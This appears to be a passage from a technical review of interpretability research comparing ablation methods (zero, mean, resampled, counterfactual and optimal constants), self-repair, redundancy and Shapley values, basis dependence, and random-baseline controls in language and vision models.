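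At the median component, the best constant and the counterfactual do nearly the same damage, but the average gap is more than eight times as large for the counterfactual. A minority of components with very large counterfactual gaps must account for this. They may be the heads that carry the names, since a counterfactual makes such a head signal a wrong name, while a good constant signals no name in particular. If so, the two methods rank the components fairly similarly but differ most on the size of the effect for the most important ones.

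Counterfactuals are also an imperfect standard, because they leave in place whatever the two prompts share. The figure of 0.907 means that the best constants agree with a method many researchers trust on this task, but both rankings could still be wrong.

### Circuits and the location of facts

Researchers who look for circuits must decide which of many components matter at once, and errors in the ranking can change the whole circuit. Li and Janson searched for sets of connections between components that could do a task with all other connections ablated. When they kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections they counted in GPT-2 small, their best circuit with optimal constants had a loss gap 32% lower than their best with counterfactuals, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. A researcher who resampled, rather than using optimal constants, would conclude that a circuit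 of this size explains much less of the model's behaviour.

The choice of replacement value also affects how good an existing circuit looks. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. With the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84% to 85% lower. For a second task, completing "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, the corresponding reductions were 42% with optimal constants and 70% to 84% with the other methods.

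Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the manual circuits came from careful study of the model and arguably contain the parts that matter. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A circuit that a person can understand may still omit components whose contributions nobody has noticed, and a method that rates it highly would then be too lenient.

Circuit scores measure how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues found that these scores are very sensitive to apparently minor details of the ablation, such as whether researchers replace whole components or only the connections between them. In their view, a score depends on the method as well as the circuit, so scores are comparable only if they were produced by the same method.

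The replacement value can also change where a model seems to store its knowledge. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They removed the information about the subject from the input, restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovered. To remove the information, they either added random noise to the subject's embeddings, as an earlier method does, or replaced the embeddings with a tuned constant, and they compared the results.

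With noise, restoring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. In the middle of the network (windows centred on layers 15 to 23), the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. A researcher using noise would conclude that many layers contribute a little, while one using the constant would conclude that a few layers contribute most of the effect. Li and Janson tuned the constant to help the restored model, which may partly explain the higher peak.

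### A reversal in Gemma-2-2B

In 2026 an independent researcher found a case in which switching from zero to the mean made an apparent mechanism disappear. The experiment used Google's Gemma-2-2B and a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature after layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which attention head drove it, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts that contained a repetition. These were the changes in the feature's activation for four of the heads:

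| Head | Set to zero | Set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The researcher had begun writing that head 3 drives the feature, but abandoned that explanation after trying mean ablation. Zero ablation and mean ablation differ only in whether they preserve the head's average output, so most of the 57% drop under zero ablation must come from losing that average.

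Head 3 may still affect the feature, because mean ablation can change a feature without changing its average. The autoencoder computes a feature's activation mainly by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, and mean ablation leaves the average of a weighted sum unchanged. Suppose the head contributes 4 to the feature on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, and everything else contributes 1. The feature then averages 3. Mean ablation fixes the head's contribution at 2, so the feature is 3 on every prompt. Its average is the same, but it no longer distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Zero ablation lowers the average to 1, a fall of 67%.

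The researcher apparently compared average activations, so mean ablation would be expected to cause only small changes whether or not the heads' variation mattered. The averages could still differ somewhat, because an MLP layer lies between the heads and the feature, the autoencoder keeps only the 100 strongest features, and the researcher seems to have used one mean for all positions. The means also came from prompts that all contained a repetition, so they may have preserved part of a repetition signal. Using means from ordinary text would better test whether head 3 turns the feature on.

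The evidence for this result is limited to one layer of one model, on artificial prompts, without resampling. The pattern appeared with three separately trained autoencoders, but the percentages come from a single run. In the same layer, ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% with both zero and mean ablation, so the two methods do not always disagree.

### Where the methods agree

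In Llama-3.1-8B, the five heads that matter most for mathematics looked similarly important whether they were set to zero or to their means. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing them lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Scores on general language tests fell by 1.0 point under both methods.

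Two of these heads account for most of the damage. Earlier work found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so their outputs should vary from problem to problem. Both methods remove that variation, which probably explains why their results agree.

Other heads in the same model seem more likely to show a difference between zero and mean ablation. Zeroing one head in the second layer lowered the average mathematics score by 81 points and the general language score by 38, and the model began to repeat itself. Zeroing a first-layer head that sends most of its attention to the start-of-text token also caused broad damage. These heads might supply constants that later layers depend on. Setting them to their means would show whether they do, but the comparison of zero and mean ablation covers only the mathematics heads.

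The comparison also doesn't cover heads that zero ablation missed. The search zeroed random sets of about 20 heads at a time and used a regression to estimate each head's effect, so all five heads matter under zero ablation. Even with zeros throughout, a search with 100 test runs found on average only a third of the top five heads identified by zeroing every head separately, and a search with 300 runs found about half. Some differences between published rankings could therefore come from noise in the search rather than from the replacement value.

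A test on Qwen2.5-32B gave the same broad answer under three methods but different details. For each of 46 tasks in language or reasoning, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed most important. It then ablated them while the model did a different task. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, when both tasks belonged to the same domain:

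| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Each of these drops is larger than the drops when the tasks came from different domains, so all three methods support the conclusion that different domains rely on different neurons. But counterfactual ablation caused drops 2.3 to 8.3 times as large as zero or mean ablation did, which is unsurprising because counterfactuals give the model evidence for the wrong answer. The most affected domain also changes, from formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation to language under zero ablation. All three tests used neurons selected with counterfactual prompts, so they do not show which neurons a search based on zeros or means would have found.

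*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has the most extensive check, covering five models and six tasks. It ablated each task's circuit during every task, first with zeros and then with means over corrupted prompts, and correlated the accuracy drops from the two kinds of ablation. For circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks, the correlation was 0.97 with either of two methods for finding the circuits. For circuits of MLP neurons, it was 0.86 with one method and 0.80 with the other. These correlations are for the main settings, which included a unit in a task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. Under a stricter rule that raised this to three quarters of the examples, the correlations for neurons rose to 0.98 and 0.97.

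The choice of scoring method had a far larger effect. Both methods use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt, but their rankings of heads and MLP blocks had an average correlation of only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher who checks only that zero and mean ablation agree could therefore miss the more serious disagreement between scoring methods.

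### When zero is the steadier choice

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used zero ablation in all their experiments because mean ablation gave results that varied much more from model to model. They trained 54 reward models, which score how good a chatbot's answer is, each to prefer helpful answers, harmless answers or both. They then ablated the 10% of neurons (probably MLP neurons) with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

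Low variance makes an experiment easier to interpret, but it doesn't make zero the better measure of importance. Zero and the mean differ most for neurons with a high average activation. Like neuron A in the example, such a neuron might add a large constant and carry little information. Zeroing many of these neurons could do similar damage in every model because it always removes a large constant. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that selecting neurons by average activation found more influential ones than selecting them at random or by how much they had changed in training. This result was likely under zero ablation, since the selection favours neurons whose activations change a lot when set to zero.

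Zeroing the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. The increase need not mean that these neurons work against helpfulness, because general damage that makes the model's scores less reliable could also cause it. Twelve of the helpfulness tests ask the model to choose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%, and such damage would move accuracy toward that level. The harmless model began well below 50% on several of these tests, and ablation moved its accuracy closer to 50% on 11 of the 12. Zeroing the helpful model's own neurons moved its accuracy closer to 50% on all 12.

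### What separates agreement from disagreement

The size of the average activation is the most obvious factor. If a neuron's mean is k standard deviations from zero, zeroing it causes 1 + k² times the expected squared change that mean ablation causes. The ratio is 1.01 when k is 0.1, 2 when k is 1, and 10 when k is 3. Means far from zero would explain why zero ablation gives such a different ranking in GPT-2 small, but this is a conjecture because none of the comparisons above reports the mean activations of the components it ablated.

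The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B, in which the feature experiment found a reversal, is also one of the five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. There, ablating a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. The difference averaged 47% of the intact accuracy with zero ablation and 53% with mean ablation. The two experiments also differ in how many components they ablated and in what they measured, and either could matter. For example, a single head with a large offset may have little influence on the result for a whole circuit.

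Measuring accuracy can also hide differences that the loss would show. Once an ablation has reduced a model to guessing, a more damaging one cannot lower its accuracy much further, so if zero and mean ablation both do this on a task, their accuracies will match even if one loss is far higher. Some of the high correlations for circuits may come from such cases. A loss gap has no such limit, and Li and Janson, who found the clearest change in ranking, measured the loss.

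The task also matters, especially for resampling. The prompts about years in Li and Janson's second task all share one template, so a donor prompt has the same words at nearly every position. Prompts in the task with names follow several templates, so a donor may have different words at almost every position. Resampling raised the loss relatively little on the task with years and a lot on the task with names. Ordinary text has no template, which suggests that resampling will exaggerate the importance of components even more when researchers measure general next-token prediction.

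Most of the reassuring results also come from an easier test than comparing rankings. The experiments on Llama, Qwen and the circuits selected components by one method, then checked whether a second replacement value caused a similar amount of damage. This check can identify components that look important only under the first method, but not components that the first method missed. Only Li and Janson ranked every component under every replacement value, and they did so in one small model on one narrow task.

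None of these studies ranks individual attention neurons. The comparisons on GPT-2 small, Gemma and Llama covered whole heads, the Qwen test covered MLP neurons, and the circuit study covered heads, MLP blocks and MLP neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues did ablate attention neurons separately from their heads, but they chose the neurons at random and ablated thousands at a time, so their results cannot show whether the replacement value changes how the neurons rank.

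We can guess at the rankings from the histograms discussed earlier. Zero, mean and peak ablation should rank the many attention neurons centred on zero in nearly the same order, because k is small for them. The minority centred elsewhere should rise in the ranking under zero ablation, and some would be false discoveries like neuron A. Tuned constants could still give a different order.

Testing this would be hard because the effect of one neuron is so small. Zeroing half of OPT 1.3B's attention neurons raised the loss by 0.95 nats, or an average of about 0.00004 nats per neuron. Measuring the KL divergence instead would take far fewer texts to detect a small change. As Li and Janson point out, the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text, while the KL divergence compares the original and ablated models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

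## Redundancy, self-repair and the choice of unit

Even with a perfect replacement value, the loss gap can misstate how much a neuron matters, because it measures the neuron's effect only while the rest of the model is intact. If other neurons carry the same information, or later layers compensate for its removal, an important neuron can seem to have no effect.

### Redundant neurons and Shapley values

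Suppose the model can make a prediction with either of two neurons. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the loss, because the other still carries the information, but ablating both raises the loss by 1 nat. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would give each an importance of zero.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the total rise in loss among the ablated neurons. When neurons are removed one by one, each neuron's marginal contribution is the amount the loss rises when it is removed. Its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible removal orders. If two neurons are redundant, removing the first might leave the loss unchanged and removing the second raise it by 1, whichever goes first. Each neuron is removed first in one order and second in the other, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

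Single ablations can also overstate the neurons' combined effect. If the model needs both neurons, ablating either one raises the loss by 1 nat, and so does ablating both. The two single-neuron loss gaps add up to 2 nats, twice the real total, while the Shapley values are again 0.5 nats each.

The marginal costs along any removal order add up to the total damage. If L_k is the loss after k removals, then

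(L_1 − L_0) + (L_2 − L_1) + … + (L_n − L_{n−1}) = L_n − L_0

because every loss in between cancels. This holds for each order and therefore for their average, so the Shapley values of all the neurons also add up to the total damage.

The curves for OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B show the loss as neurons are removed in random order. A curve's total rise, divided by the number of neurons, estimates their average Shapley value, but it doesn't show how much each neuron contributes. If removing one neuron raises the loss by 1 nat and removing another has no effect, the average curve for the pair goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Two independent neurons that each raise the loss by 0.5 nats when removed produce the same curve.

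Estimating individual Shapley values takes a lot of computation. Going through OPT's 49,152 attention neurons one by one in a single order requires 49,152 measurements of the loss, and a usable average needs many orders. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead measures how much a component's effect grows after the researcher removes a chosen set of other components.

The main example is a task in which GPT-2 small names the recipient in a sentence. Three heads help copy the right name to the output, and the intact model scores that name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating all three heads lowers this lead by only 0.28, because the contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

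The paper also proves that examining components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A better replacement value would not reveal such a backup, because the other components are still working.

### How later layers repair the damage

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and they measure it by comparing a head's direct and total effects on a token's score. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the score straight through the residual stream to the final layer, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the head. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3, or 60%.

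McGrath and colleagues found self-repair when they resampled the outputs of whole layers on factual prompts. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of the repair came from later attention layers, which contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top token but lowered it less after the ablation. The developers had trained this model without dropout, so it had not learned self-repair from having parts removed during training.

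*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. It covered models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on up to 1 million tokens of the Pile, mainly using replacement values resampled from unrelated text. Later layers partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation. The paper gives no overall percentage for repair, because dividing by direct effects close to zero produces meaningless extremes.

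Some of this repair requires no later head or neuron to respond. Before the model turns the residual stream into scores, LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, the change in a token's score is

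Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect

where Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has restored 38% of the direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough indication. They used the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect and limited the restored share for each token to 0–100%. A higher score doesn't guarantee a lower loss, because a smaller divisor stretches the scores of all tokens. This makes the prediction more confident, which helps when the right token already scores highest and hurts when a wrong one does.

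The replacement value affects this mechanism too. Ablating one head in Pythia-160M shrank the divisor on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the right token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token. But for one head in GPT-2 small, all three values had similar effects on the divisor.

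Self-repair can also come from MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron restored 10% of the direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

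Whether to report such a head's effect as 1 or 0.3 depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding whether to prune the head needs the 0.3, while a researcher studying what it writes needs the direct effect of 1.

### Does ablation switch the repair on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the units that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it, and that ablation merely releases them. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the signal. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 other units, including some individual attention neurons.

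The contribution of 68 of the 81 units changed roughly linearly, and 52 of these units counteracted the signal. If a unit were a backup that switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would instead have stayed flat and then jumped.

Their analysis also shows why different replacement values can produce different amounts of apparent self-repair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, removes the signal. Zero ablation puts it twice as far below the midpoint as the false statement does, and so signals "false" strongly on both statements. A unit that opposes the neuron would then seem to compensate on the true statement and do the reverse on the false one.

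Ahmad and colleagues propose this as the single explanation of self-repair, but their evidence is too narrow to establish that. They studied only one task, which had a one-word answer, and chose units by whether their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures need not conflict, because replacing the values of one or two neurons with those from a nearly identical sentence probably changes the length of the residual stream less than ablating a whole head.

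Self-repair can also run out as more heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. As the removals accumulated, the backup response grew and the heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until they had almost no suppression left by the tenth removal. Something similar could help explain why the later removal steps did more damage in OPT and Mistral.

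### Changes in later attention patterns

Ablating a neuron can also change where later heads attend, because they compute their queries and keys from the altered residual stream. Suppose a later head gives two earlier positions scores of 2 and 1, and therefore weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the ablation lowers the first score to 0, the weights swap and the head draws mostly on the second position.

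Aoyama and Wilcox compared two ways of ablating a head to separate its effect on later attention patterns from its other effects. In full ablation, they set the head's output to zero and let every later layer recompute its attention. In pattern-preserving ablation, they recorded the intact model's attention weights, then reused them in a second run with the head's output set to zero. The ablation could then change the information that later heads copied, but not the positions they copied it from.

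The two methods gave similar results, but Aoyama and Wilcox measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times, not next-token loss, and their models had at most 410 million parameters. On another measure, the methods could still differ greatly for heads that matter mainly by directing later attention.

Pattern-preserving ablation does not remove all of a head's influence, because the recorded attention weights come from a run in which the head was intact and can still carry its information about the text. Reusing them also prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere. Full ablation is the more natural way to measure how much worse a model predicts without a neuron, and comparing the two methods shows how much of the damage passes through attention patterns.

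### Which coordinates count as neurons?

As the discussion of peak ablation showed, two versions of a model can have different attention neurons but the same outputs. Multiplying a head's W_V (and any value bias) by an invertible matrix M changes its activations from z to Mz, and multiplying W_O by M⁻¹ cancels the change. In Mistral, the four heads that share a set of values must all use the same M.

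Zero ablation of the whole head has the same effect in every version because M maps the zero vector to itself. Mean ablation also has the same effect in every version, because if μ is the mean of z, then the mean of Mz is Mμ, and the head adds W_O M⁻¹ M μ = W_O μ. The best constant vector is also multiplied by M, but the vector of separate peaks generally is not, as in the earlier example with the sum and difference of two neurons.

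For single neurons, the effects of even zero and mean ablation depend on the choice of coordinates, and so does redundancy. Suppose the two redundant neurons always share the same value s. An equivalent head could use half their sum and half their difference, which are always s and 0. Zeroing the first new neuron removes both copies and raises the loss by 1 nat, while zeroing the second has no effect. The Shapley values are therefore 1 and 0 instead of 0.5 each. Removing one neuron at random does not raise the loss in the original head but raises it by 0.5 nats on average in the new one, so the removal curve also changes, although its end point is the same.

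The loss cannot favour certain coordinates, since all the equivalent versions make the same predictions, but the training algorithm can. Adam, a widely used algorithm, scales the update to each weight using that weight's past gradients, so its solution can depend on the choice of coordinates. In a matrix-fitting experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent reached the same solution up to rounding error. Adam's results were not systematically worse after the rotation, and the paper points out that no set of axes can be best on average when the random starting weights have no preferred direction.

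*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) provides some evidence from transformers as well. Rotating the weights of value layers during training affected the loss more noticeably than rotating most other types of layer. But rotating only the weights that feed into each neuron, which doesn't mix the neurons, was no less harmful, so the result may reflect the axes of the layer's input rather than those of its neurons.

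*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) proposes adding random value biases during training to remove an attention head's freedom to rotate. A head with d neurons needs biases in at least d independent directions, because a single direction would leave it free to rotate in the others. This would fix a set of axes but wouldn't guarantee that each neuron had a distinct role.

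An older control from image models could test whether neurons matter more than random directions in a layer. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared zeroing a learned unit with zeroing a random direction. To zero a random direction, they applied a random rotation to the layer's units, zeroed one rotated coordinate and undid the rotation. Learned units mattered considerably more than random directions for recognising particular classes, but only slightly more for overall accuracy. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23%.

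The image models apply ReLU to each unit separately, which can lead training to favour the units' axes. Attention neurons have no such per-unit nonlinearity. To test whether the choice of neurons in OPT is arbitrary, a researcher could rotate every head's values at random, undo the rotation in W_O and measure the removal curve again. Matching curves would not prove that the original neurons are arbitrary, because average loss could fail to reveal specialised neurons, as overall accuracy did in the image models.

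### Separating a component's role from the size of the disturbance

A large loss gap may show only that the model is fragile, so researchers compare it with the damage from ablating random components. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for a copying task, then measured their effect on new data. The effect was much larger than that of random heads, including heads matched by layer. The p-value was 0.001, about the lowest possible with the 1,000 random draws used.

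Huang also found that zeroing heads after the output projection (W_O), rather than before it, gives the wrong ranking. The effects measured at the two points were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. After W_O, each coordinate mixes contributions from all the heads in the layer, so a block of coordinates there doesn't correspond to one head.

A single random set of heads can be a misleading baseline, because scores can vary widely between sets. *Inherited Heads* (2026) drew five sets of 29 heads in the audio model Ultravox, each with the same number of heads per layer. Their scores on a test of steering the model ranged from 0.008 to 0.650. In Qwen2-Audio, five sets of 34 heads ranged only from 0.133 to 0.158. The number of random sets also limits how low the p-value can be. A set that beats all of 20 random ones has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.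 *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used 20 random sets for some comparisons and 250 for others. With 250, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.004.

Sets with the same number of components can disturb the model by different amounts. If two neurons have output vectors of equal length, zeroing one with an activation of 2 moves the residual stream ten times as far as zeroing one with an activation of 0.2. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds random features to its control set until their combined contribution to the stream is about as long as that of the features under test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also matches damage and depth. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it kept the 16 most similar to the three name-copying heads. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups. The score was 0.40, where 0.5 is chance, compared with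 about 0.94 when the name-copying heads were removed.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) match the size of the disturbance exactly. Mean ablation changes a block's output x by Δ = x̄ − x, where x̄ is its mean. For the control, they shuffle the entries of Δ and add the result to the intact output. If Δ is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), the shuffled version might be (0.1, 0.6, −0.2). The two have the same length but different directions, so any difference in damage between mean ablation and the control must come from the direction of the change.

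In the smallest MambaVision model, an image classifier tested on 50,000 photographs, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The control, a shuffled version of the same change, lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. For the most damaging block, ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and the control by 1.29. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control, so the test can detect a difference.

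The blocks' information may still matter even though the control does similar damage. The control leaves the original output in place and adds noise, whereas the ablation removes information, so the two could do equal harm for different reasons. Redundancy can also hide what a block contributes. When Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the separate effects. With shuffled changes that kept the blocks' disturbances aligned with one another, the combined damage was only 2.5 times the sum.

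The test could be adapted to a single attention neuron. Replacing its activation z with c moves the residual stream by (c − z) times its output vector w, so the control would add (c − z) times a shuffled copy of w to the intact stream. In language models, shuffling might move large entries of w into the few dimensions that hold massive activations. Kousar and Zia's second control avoids this by flipping the signs of random entries, but it leaves about half of the entries unchanged. Running either control for both zero and peak ablation would show whether zero ablation does more damage only because it moves the stream further.
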